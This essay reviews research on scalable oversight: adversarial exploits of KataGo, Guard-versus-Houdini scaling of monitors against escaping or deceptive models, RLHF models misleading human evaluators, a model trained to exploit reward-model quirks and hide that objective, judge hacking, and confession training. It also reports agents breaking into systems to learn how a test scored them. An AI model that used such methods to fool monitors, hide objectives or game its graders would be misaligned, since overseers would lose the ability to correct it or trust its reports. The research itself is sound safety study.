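A program can beat a far more capable opponent by exploiting a single weakness, and the clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. The Go program KataGo plays much better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, even though it loses to human amateurs. KataGo is an opponent rather than an overseer, but it has a similar problem because it has to judge positions that another program has steered it into.

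Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo combines a neural network with search. Wang and colleagues could run the network on any position, but they could not see its weights, and KataGo did not learn during the attack. Their program started with random weights and practiced against copies of KataGo, first older versions that did no search and then stronger ones. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

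The program wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%. It often detects the danger just one move before it loses the ring.

More search helped KataGo surprisingly little. The attacking program used 600 search steps per move. When KataGo used 4,096, about seven times as many, it lost 97% of games. When it used ten million, about 17,000 times as many as the attacker, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Each move at that setting takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. An overseer that can use far more computation than the system it judges may therefore remain easy to exploit if the extra computation doesn't correct the weakness being exploited.

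### A rough model of KataGo and an exact one

Wang and colleagues also compared two ways for their program to predict KataGo's replies when planning ahead. Rough prediction takes each reply directly from KataGo's network, without any search. Exact simulation runs KataGo's full search for each reply, which multiplies the computation by the number of steps in that search.

Exact simulation gave the final program no advantage against a KataGo that used up to 128 search steps. The rough model was wrong about how KataGo chose its moves, but the program won anyway. It had practiced against a KataGo that searched, so it had probably learned to allow for what the model left out.

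An earlier program had practiced only against KataGo without search, and won by tricking it into ending the game too soon. When KataGo used just eight search steps per move, this program won 15% of games using the rough model of KataGo and 88% when it simulated KataGo exactly. The two results suggest that a rough model can be enough after practice against the real opponent, but may fail when the opponent changes its behavior. A developer who changed how the copies review reports might therefore disrupt a writer that had learned to get past the old procedure.

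The AI writing the accounts report shares the copies' weights, so it would have better access to them than Wang and colleagues had to KataGo, but it has no such access to the human.

The trained program won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, while still predicting their moves as if they were KataGo. But a Go expert on the team studied its games, learned the strategy and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also beat Leela Zero. So several systems can share a weakness even if a program trained to exploit one of them does badly against the others.

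### Defenses that stop only the known attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The attacking program soon won almost no games against the new versions. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computation as before, and it won 47% of games against a version of KataGo that used 4,096 search steps.

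Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly and found that new attackers could beat all of them. KataGo's developers had introduced the first defense, which was to have KataGo practice on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for a new weakness and KataGo then learned to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

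| Defense | Attacker's computation, as a share of the defender's | Defender's search steps | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense, last attacker | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense, separate attacker | Under 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | – | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The separate attacker in the third row won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 search steps. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But the defenders did not learn to resist the ring in general. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on it, and human players handle the ring easily once someone explains it.

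Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly to blame. A program that practices only against an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. A writer and a panel of its copies that train only against each other could have the same problem. One remedy Tseng and colleagues suggest is a defender that keeps updating while attackers learn to exploit it.

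### Overseers of known relative strength

KataGo was much stronger than its attacker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the outcome depends on the difference in strength. They call the overseer the Guard and the system trying to evade it the Houdini. For each game, every language model has one Elo rating as a Guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H. The Guard's chance of winning is

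p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once there is nothing more to gain.

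The table shows their estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points higher.

| Game | Houdini | Guard | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | A secret killer tries to avoid being voted out | Five villagers discuss whom to vote out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters argue for opposite answers | A judge picks one | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A programmer hides a fault in working code | Five reviews of the code, decided by majority | 10.0% |
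| Wargames | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company | A monitor tries to contain it | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is the highest, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The estimates also extend beyond the data, because the general ratings of the 14 models differed by at most 274 points. In an online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team adds that success falls almost to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

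All four figures assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose that one point of general rating adds one point to a model's rating in either role, and that a Guard has a head start of h points over a Houdini of equal general strength. With n equal steps, the chance of success across a gap of D points is

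(1 + 10^((D/n − h)/400))^(−n).

This formula shows how much depends on the head start that a game gives the Guard.

| Guard's head start | Equal strength | 400-point gap, one step | 400-point gap, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| 200 | 76% | 24% | 25% |
| 400 | 91% | 50% | 58% |
| 800 | 99% | 91% | 94% |

An overseer made of copies starts out as strong as the system it oversees, but its chances also depend on the task. Backdoor Code favors the Guard. Even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards, so a Guard of equal strength should win at least about half the time. But stronger models gained more as Houdinis than as Guards, which could eventually reverse that advantage. In the other three games, they gained more as Guards.

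Backdoor Code and Mafia closely resemble the accounts case when the same model plays both sides, with one run of the model trying to get past five others. In one Mafia game, Gemini 2.0 Flash played every character. A villager tried to work out how the killer would behave and concluded that in the killer's place "I'd be doing exactly what I'm doing now". Christiano expected copies to create this difficulty for each other, but here it made the overseer's task harder.

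Stronger models more often produced a fault that worked as intended, but their working faults were no more likely to get past the reviewers. However, Engels and colleagues only prompted the models to deceive and did not train them to do it well. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable.

### Training without prediction

Reinforcement learning can find an evaluator's weaknesses even if the model never predicts a verdict. Suppose the writer leaves out bad news in 1% of its reports, and the panel approves 70% of those reports but only 60% of honest ones. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies the odds of an omission by

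e^(η × 0.1),

where η is the learning rate and 0.1 is the difference between the two approval rates. With η = 1, a hundred updates multiply the odds by about 22,000, and the writer then leaves out bad news in 99.6% of its reports.

In this example, the panel does all the judging and the writer only repeats what worked. How quickly training detects a difference in approval rates between reports with omissions and honest reports depends on the size of the difference, not on how much thought goes into each verdict. With about 180 verdicts on each kind of report, a difference of 0.1 is twice its standard error, whether a verdict takes a tired reviewer one minute or ten copies a month. If 1% of reports contain omissions at the start, the writer would have to produce about 18,000 reports to make 180 omissions, so a rare or complicated trick takes longer to find. If the panel approves omissions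 less often than honest reports, the same process removes them.

A research team studied this process in a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A 7-billion-parameter language model received six good words and four bad ones and had to give a one-word clue. A guessing program then picked words in order of their similarity to the clue until it hit a bad one. The true score was the number of good words it picked before the bad one.

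The language model trained on an overseer's estimate of that score. The overseers were short programs with deliberate flaws. One ignored two of the four bad words, and another underestimated how similar two of the bad words were to the clue. In some runs, the language model also earned extra reward when a flawed overseer rated it higher than a flawless one would have.

The team also gave the overseer a critic, which pointed out bad words that the guesser was likely to pick too soon. The overseer then only had to decide whether any objection was valid. The critic was another fine-tuned version of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the two trained side by side. The table shows the true scores after training.

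| Overseer | Critic | True score | True score with extra reward for fooling the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | No | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Ignores two bad words | No | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Ignores two bad words | Yes | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Underestimates two bad words | No | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Underestimates two bad words | Yes | 2.60 | 2.40 |

The critic almost completely compensated for the overseer's failure to look at some words, even when the model had an incentive to exploit it. The critic also seemed to limit the damage when the overseer misjudged words, though training with a critic ran for twice as many steps as training without one.

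That second benefit disappeared when the team replaced the trained model with a simple search, which generated random clues and kept the ones the overseer scored highest. When the overseer underestimated two bad words and the search had the extra incentive, the true score was 1.16 with or without the critic, which could direct the overseer's attention but not correct its judgments. The overseer's own estimate was about 3.9.

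### People misled after training on human feedback

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training produces the same effect in people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. They did not ask either model to deceive anyone.

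They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the results. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program. Training raised these evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share of outputs that were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the readers' approval rate rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The students' approval rate for wrong programs rose by 18 points.

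The trained question-answerer was more likely to invent evidence or quote only evidence that supported its answer. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The models never trained on the verdicts of the people who later judged them. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, compared with 0.63 between two human evaluators. It therefore predicted a person's judgment almost as well as another person did, without any model of human reasoning. This supports the view that a rough model of the overseer is enough, at least when the overseer is an unassisted human who is short on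 time.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The same kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did no better than chance on the models trained with RLHF. A monitor designed to detect deliberate deception may therefore miss misleading behavior that the model didn't plan.

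The human evaluators could run code and reread the passage, but they had no help from an AI system. With more time, they might also have caught more errors. The nearest evidence on a judge as capable as the system is the experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, described earlier, in which a model that learned from its own approval often became more convincing but no more accurate.

### People who get help from the model they judge

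*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied human overseers who got help from the system they were judging. In one of its two studies, people read long answers by GPT-4 and could check them online. Half of them also received a research guide that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answers. The guide gave them no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong.

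In the other study, 192 people discussed difficult two-option questions with GPT-4 and then answered them. The researchers had chosen questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told participants that it was usually but not always correct. Some participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both options. This did not raise their overall accuracy, but it helped on questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Asking copies to argue against a report may therefore be most useful where false approvals occur.

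Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than either could alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that much of the team's advantage came from people simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy helps an overseer only while the human knows things the model doesn't.

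Nobody had trained GPT-4 to mislead the participants in either study. The results show that help from the same model can fail even without an adversary, but they don't measure how much worse that help would do against a writer that had learned what the human and the copies tend to approve.

### A model that learned to please its grader

Researchers can tell a model about a new preference of its evaluator to test whether the model is trying to please the evaluator or only repeating what training rewarded. If it is trying to please the evaluator, it will change its behavior to suit the new preference. Otherwise, it will ignore the information.

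Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, describe a model that Anthropic trained to have this kind of objective.

1. They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained it on more than 500,000 invented documents. These described 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate.
2. They fine-tuned the model on examples that exploited 47 of the errors, and removed any examples in which the other five could have applied.
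3. They used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that really did make the 47 errors. It also gave very low scores to responses that mentioned the errors.

The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the opportunity.

| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 33% | 34% |
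| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates are above zero because some recipes call for chocolate anyway. Training more than doubled the rate for the five held-out errors, although it never rewarded the model for exploiting them. One of these errors was a supposed preference for poems that end with extra lines about the poem. The model had only read about that preference, but it began adding such lines.

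The model also used information it first saw after training. Marks and colleagues gave it several news articles, one of which described a new error in reward models, and asked about a different article. The fully trained model was more likely to exploit the error than to follow similar quirks attributed to mathematicians or academic reviewers. The original model showed almost no such difference. When Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the invented documents, the model exploited unrewarded errors much less often, so its behavior depended on what it knew about the evaluator.

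This is verdict prediction in the sense used earlier, and it needed very little computation because the model could predict, without simulating a reward model, that it would favor chocolate. A writer could use facts about its copies in the same way if its training data included research on the habits of AI judges. But the evaluator in this experiment followed a short list of fixed rules spelled out in the documents, while a panel of copies that reasons before it votes may have habits that nobody has written down.

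The training also taught the model to hide its objective. Before reinforcement learning, the model discussed the errors in 39% of its responses to questions designed to expose that objective. Afterwards, it did so in 3%. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three with access to the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

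Models may also try to find out how an evaluator works if they haven't been told. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test scored them.

### How close the experiments come to the exact case

None of these experiments has all the features of the accounts case, in which training rewards a writer for winning the approval of a human who is assisted by copies of that writer.

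| Experiment | Evaluator | Help from the same or a closely related model | Did the system train against the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues; Tseng and colleagues | A much stronger Go program | None | Yes |
| Engels and colleagues, same model in both roles | Equal in ability | Five runs in Mafia and Backdoor Code | No |
| Codenames | A simple program, usually with a flaw | A critic in some runs | Yes |
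| Wen and colleagues | People with little time | None | Yes, through a substitute |
| Recchia and colleagues | People without specialist knowledge | Advice or arguments from the same model | No |
| Marks and colleagues | A simulated reward model with fixed rules | None | Yes |

The Codenames experiment most resembles the accounts case, because the overseer has a critic from the same base model and the clue-giver trains on the result. But its overseer is a short program standing in for the human, and the clues are single words.

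These experiments also don't separate an overseer's accuracy from its predictability. The critic in Codenames helped the overseer notice words it would have ignored, which is enough to explain why the clue-giver was less successful at exploiting the overseer. To test the copies argument, researchers would need two overseers that make the same number of mistakes, with one overseer's mistakes taking much more computation to predict. They could then train the same model against each overseer and compare the number of false approvals.

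## Whether a harder-to-predict overseer makes honesty easier to learn

A panel of copies could be very hard to predict and still fail to make the accounts writer honest. The copies argument works only if the copies make the overseer's mistakes hard to predict without a lot of computation, training avoids policies that need a lot of computation, and honest reporting needs less computation than any other policy that scores well.

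Training may not avoid policies that need more computation. A typical network does about the same amount of arithmetic for every word it writes, whether or not its answer is honest. Training disfavors a policy for its extra computation only if the network can't fit the computation in, the policy takes more examples to learn, or the developer has added a penalty for computation. The Alignment Research Center made a similar point in 2022 about contest entries that relied on AI assistants. A simulator of an assisted human might be too slow or complex, but proponents would need a new argument that it is, and that its complexity matters for predicting the training data.

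### A writer with one exception

Training can also favor a mostly honest policy over a fully honest one. In Christiano's illustrative figures, honest translation takes 10,000 bits to specify. Suppose the copies make the overseer harder to predict, so that predicting it takes 30,000 bits, but they never follow up on documents in Portuguese. A third policy, which reports honestly except that it ignores bad news in Portuguese, takes only 60 bits more than honest translation.

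By the earlier calculation, each false approval in the training data counts against an honest policy by about 6.6 bits. The table shows how many false approvals, all involving Portuguese documents, would make each dishonest policy more probable than the honest one.

| Policy | Bits | False approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10,000 | – |
| Honest except on Portuguese documents | 10,060 | 10 |
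| Predicts the overseer in full | 30,000 | About 3,000 |

Adding copies could double the last policy's bits without changing the exception at all, unless one of the new copies reads Portuguese.

The exception may be simpler than honesty. If 200 of the 10,000 bits are needed only to report what Portuguese documents say, a writer that ignores those documents takes 9,860 bits. Training would then favor that writer even with no false approvals, provided no training case penalizes the omission. The Alignment Research Center described a similar mixture. When a system develops a new way of representing the world, an honest reporter has to learn to translate that too, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be simpler. The resulting reporter is honest about some of what the system knows and says what people would believe about the rest.

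### Attacks on the two-headed network

Hubinger's follow-up with Christiano, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, looks for dishonest networks that would be simpler than the honest one in Christiano's two-headed scheme. It addresses only the first half of the plan, which is to make honesty as simple as predicting a lone person. The copies assisting the overseer would matter in the second half, when the developer rules out the network that predicts a lone person.

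The follow-up divides the parameters into two sets. The second contains the model of people, and the first contains everything else. The first set imposes a test on the second, which is that honest answers must match predicted human answers. Specifying this test takes bits, but whatever it determines about the second set takes no additional bits.

One difficulty, which the post calls bit-splitting, is that the two sets are very unequal in size. Suppose a network has to store ten units of information, and the prior penalizes the sum of the squares of the amounts in each set. An even split has a penalty of 5² + 5² = 50, while a split of nine and one has a penalty of 9² + 1² = 82. The honest network needs the uneven split because its model of people is a small part of what it knows, whereas a dishonest network that doesn't use the test can split its knowledge evenly. Christiano had avoided the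 problem by assuming that half of the world model went into each set. If the prior penalized the plain sum, both splits would have a penalty of ten, but nobody knows which prior better describes real training. Hubinger had no satisfactory solution, though he suggested networks that can grow, with a penalty proportional to their size.

Dishonest networks can also use the test to save bits. For example, a network could require its world model to predict one part of every training input from another part. This requirement determines most of the world model, so specifying the rest takes very few bits. Hubinger proposes applying the test to all possible inputs instead of the training data. A dishonest network would then need a way to recognize realistic inputs, which might take about as many bits as the world model itself.

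This patch creates a new problem, which Hubinger calls "rocks for brains." Across all possible inputs, people often get things wrong, so the test can't require the honest head to match their answers on questions they couldn't understand. But then a model in which people understand nothing doesn't have to match their answers on any question.

Suppose such a model takes five bits to specify. A random model of people then passes the test at least one time in 32, so the test saves about five bits instead of 10,000. In Christiano's figures, the honest network would take N + 10,995 bits, compared with N + 1,000 for an ordinary predictor of people. This happens even if the honest network doesn't use the ignorant people, because they make the test easy to pass and an easy test saves few bits.

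| Attack | Status in the follow-up |
|---|---|
| Uneven split between the parameter sets | Unsolved; networks that can grow might help |
| Test that the world model is logically consistent | Possibly patched, if the honest network adds the same test and the savings don't overlap |
| Test that the world model predicts the training data | Probably patched by testing all inputs |
| People who never cause events that are complicated to predict | Partly patched, by a factor of two |
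| People who understand nothing | Unsolved and "basically fatal" to the patched version |

Hubinger thought a simple definition of basic factual questions that doesn't refer to a model of people might solve the last problem. The test could then require agreement only on those questions.

### Reporters that randomize or disguise themselves

The contest entries tried to recognize human simulators by their behavior. One group relied on a simulator giving the same answer whenever the evidence looks the same to a person. If two companies have identical ledgers but only one has a hidden side letter, a writer that reports what the panel would believe writes the same report for both. The developer could therefore reward writers whose reports vary with what they know.

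The Alignment Research Center responded by describing a reporter that uses the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its reports vary as much as the developer wants, but it is as likely to give a warning about a company without a side letter as about a company with one.

Other entrants wanted to check whether a reporter's internal activity helps a second model predict human behavior. A human simulator's activity should help a lot, while an honest translator's should help little. The counterexample is a simulator scrambled so that it still produces the right answers but nobody can adapt it to another task.

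If the copies made simulating the whole panel harder than translating honestly, both counterexamples would fail, because they assume that simulation is easier. The copies would not rule out a writer that is honest with one exception, because that writer never simulates the whole panel.

In another group of entries, the developer trains the model with a series of increasingly careful overseers, such as a human with one copy of the model, then ten, then a hundred, hoping that it will extrapolate to the truth. The model might instead learn to predict a human with a thousand copies, who may still miss some kinds of deception. If the developer labels each example with the number of copies, the model may simply learn how the verdict depends on that number.

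### Training follows the average reward

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when an overseer can verify only one of two answers. In one task, a model reads a short program and calls it correct or buggy. To answer "buggy", it has to supply an input on which the program fails, and a test confirms the failure. No test can confirm that a program is correct, so "correct" always earns a reward, even when it is a bluff. The accounts case has the same asymmetry, since the writer can produce a side letter but can't briefly prove that there isn't one.

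Let b be the reward for "correct", r the reward for a working counterexample, and p the probability that the model's counterexample works. On a buggy program, bluffing earns b and an honest attempt earns pr on average, so honesty should survive when

pr/b > 1.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on programs, logic problems and school mathematics, in seven conditions. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. In some runs just above the threshold, the model first became less honest, because being rewarded for calling correct programs "correct" also taught it to say this about buggy ones.

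With p = 0.7 and b = 1, an honest disclosure has to earn more than 1.43 to beat bluffing. If copies catch 30% of bluffs and a caught bluff earns nothing, the average bluff earns 0.7, and a disclosure has to earn only more than 1. Here the copies make honesty relatively more rewarding by catching bluffs, whether or not the model can predict the copies.

Bottman and Oblomkov also replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward as the checker at the start of training. On a logic task with pr/b = 0.95, all four runs with the real checker ended between 68% and 85% honest, while the model ended up bluffing in all four runs with the lottery. The model's attempts improved during training, and only the real checker rewarded better attempts more. Only the rewards for honest answers were random, not those for bluffs, so this didn't test the copies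 argument. But it shows that unpredictable rewards don't by themselves favor honesty.

A lie detector can also change the average reward without making the trained model honest. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a detector that reads a model's internal activity. When it flagged an answer, a simulated expert judged that answer; otherwise, a simulated cheap reviewer did. When a lie was paired with a truthful answer, the lie was labeled as better about 73% of the time if the detector had missed it and 12% of the time if the detector had caught it.

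The lowest hit rate tested was 60%. At that rate, the labels favor the truthful answer in about 64% of pairs, so a model that could only lie always or never would score better by never lying. Yet training produced mostly honest models only when the detector caught at least about 90% of lies. The reward models explain much of this gap. The better a reward model learned to score undetected lies above honest answers, the more undetected deception the trained model produced. Training had taught the models to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed, much like the writer that ignores Portuguese documents.

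When the detector caught 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception fell with model size, from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. However, detectors trained on one kind of data sometimes flagged a large share of truthful answers in another.

### Learning the truth from a supervisor who makes mistakes

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model copies a weak supervisor's mistakes. They trained a large model on labels from a much smaller one and measured how much of the gap the large model closed between the small model's accuracy and its own full ability. They also measured how often the large model agreed with the small one. If it always agreed, it would be no more accurate than the small model.

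The students usually became more accurate than their supervisors but copied some of their errors. Larger students copied fewer than smaller ones, even though training rewarded them for matching every label. Adding a term to the training objective that reinforced the students' own confident answers reduced the copying further.

An experiment in the paper's appendix is more relevant to the copies argument, because it varied how easily the student could reproduce errors in its labels. The student was a simple classifier that used a language model's internal features. One supervisor used a subset of the same features, so the student could imitate it perfectly, and largely did. When the labels instead contained random errors, which the student couldn't predict, it learned something much closer to the truth. Errors that are harder to predict can make the truth easier to learn, at least for a simple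 classifier.

But a panel's mistakes may not be random, and skipping Portuguese documents is an easy pattern to learn. Burns and colleagues also warned that copying errors may be a bigger problem in future, because advanced models will probably represent human behavior better than the student models in their experiments represented a small model's errors.

Models may keep representing the truth even when they give false answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly in systematic ways whenever "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity in truthful cases. In the untruthful cases, the best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between the truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. In one of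 the logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov found that a classifier from before the model's training could still detect the truth after the model had learned to bluff. So a developer may be able to recover the truth from a model's internal activity even when training has not made its answers honest.

There is some evidence that honest answering carries over to new situations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an earlier method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, that taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and also made them more likely to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests. But an admission draws on information the model already has about itself, so it may not show whether the model would report something its overseer had consistently misunderstood.

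### Confessions

OpenAI's confession training, published in 2025, has a model complete a task and then write a separate report on how well it followed its instructions. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and the report doesn't affect the reward for the original task. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its bad behavior.

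Their argument doesn't require a judge that is hard to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward. After cheating, the model can show the judge exactly how it did so. If the judge accepts that evidence more than 50% of the time, confessing earns more than a denial that works 50% of the time, which is why they call honesty the path of least resistance.

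In one experiment, a judge that was poor at counting graded a model on writing sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to add "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long, and the judge became worse at noticing failures in the answers. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Once the model admits that a sentence is the wrong length, even a weak judge can confirm it.

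In later tests on unfamiliar tasks, confession training generally made models more likely to admit bad behavior. Results got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, but most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to avoid a high score. Models were also more likely to fail to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose.

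A reader objected that this may not work when the misbehavior is hard for people to notice. The model could learn to say what a person would conclude from the easily visible evidence, which would make it a human simulator. A false report that everything is fine would then be as hard to check as the original work. The reader imagined a judge with a 0.1% chance of noticing that a model had tampered with a measurement and a 5% chance of misunderstanding a truthful explanation of the tampering. Silence would succeed 99.9% of the time and honesty 95%, so training would favor silence.

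A bonus of just over 5% for confessing would reverse this, by the same comparison of pr with b. If the judge understood only one confession in five, a confession would have to earn five times as much as silence. But a bonus that large might encourage false confessions. When Bottman and Oblomkov set pr/b to 3, two models judging programs called about half of the correct programs buggy.

The reader agreed that confessions can reveal things people would have missed, as long as models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with. One of the researchers replied that a model that can't predict this perfectly is safer confessing, especially if the judge can use more computation than the model. This raises the same question as the dispute over copies, which is whether a model can predict an overseer that uses more computation than it does. But in the example with the 0.1% chance,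 the model doesn't need to predict individual verdicts, because staying silent earns more on average.

### Experiments that vary the overseer

No known experiment varies the overseer's computation or the number of copies assisting it and measures how honest the trained model becomes. The closest experiments measure accuracy on mathematics problems.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on its own estimate of whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three evaluators from other model families didn't prevent the collapse. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) traces such failures to errors that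 judges share, which neither averaging nor voting removes.

Giving the evaluator the true answer in 1% of cases largely prevented the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts think this anchors the evaluator's idea of correctness. The form of the reward may also have helped. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to the answer being right, so a false answer could lose far more if the evaluator recognized it than it gained if the evaluator accepted it.

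Bigger judges can be harder to fool. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against judges of different sizes from the same family. Late in training, the judge of equal size accepted 98% of wrong answers, the 3-billion-parameter judge 78%, and the 7-billion-parameter judge 54%. The larger judges were already better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training began, so the result may have nothing to do with how hard they were to predict. Judges of about 7 or 8 billion parameters from different families also differed widely in how thoroughly a model could fool them.

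*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like a panel of copies. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, a critic with the same weights criticized its solutions, and a weaker model judged them. Without the critic, the solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. With the critic, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and stayed there. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, letting the solver reply to the critic made up for most of the loss.

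In preliminary tests, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver brought no improvement, which may mean that a copy needs to keep adapting to be useful. But when the critic did keep learning, it also learned to mislead the judge. Without a limit on the length of its criticisms, it soon won almost every debate by being long-winded.

To run the test proposed earlier, researchers could invent several thousand companies, plant side letters in some of their files, and train the same writer against three equally accurate overseers. Each overseer would miss 10% of the letters the writer omits and reject 5% of honest reports, but they would miss different letters.

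- A simple overseer would miss every letter in Portuguese.
- A panel of copies would miss whichever letters its search failed to find. The researchers would vary the number of copies and adjust the difficulty of the files to keep the miss rate at 10%.
- A random overseer would use a secret key to decide which letters to miss.

If approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, a writer that leaves out every letter would average 0.1, compared with 0.95 for an honest writer. A dishonest writer could outscore an honest one only by recognizing which letters the overseer would miss. Before training the writer, the researchers should train other copies to predict what each overseer will miss and record how much computation that takes, because a larger panel may be no harder to predict.

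If making prediction harder leads to honesty, the writer should omit fewer letters as predicting the panel takes more computation, until it is about as honest as the writer trained against the random overseer. If a rough model of the panel is enough, the writer should keep omitting the kinds of letters that the panel tends to miss. The researchers could then give the writer a kind of bad news that never came up in training, such as a pending lawsuit, and see whether it reports that too.
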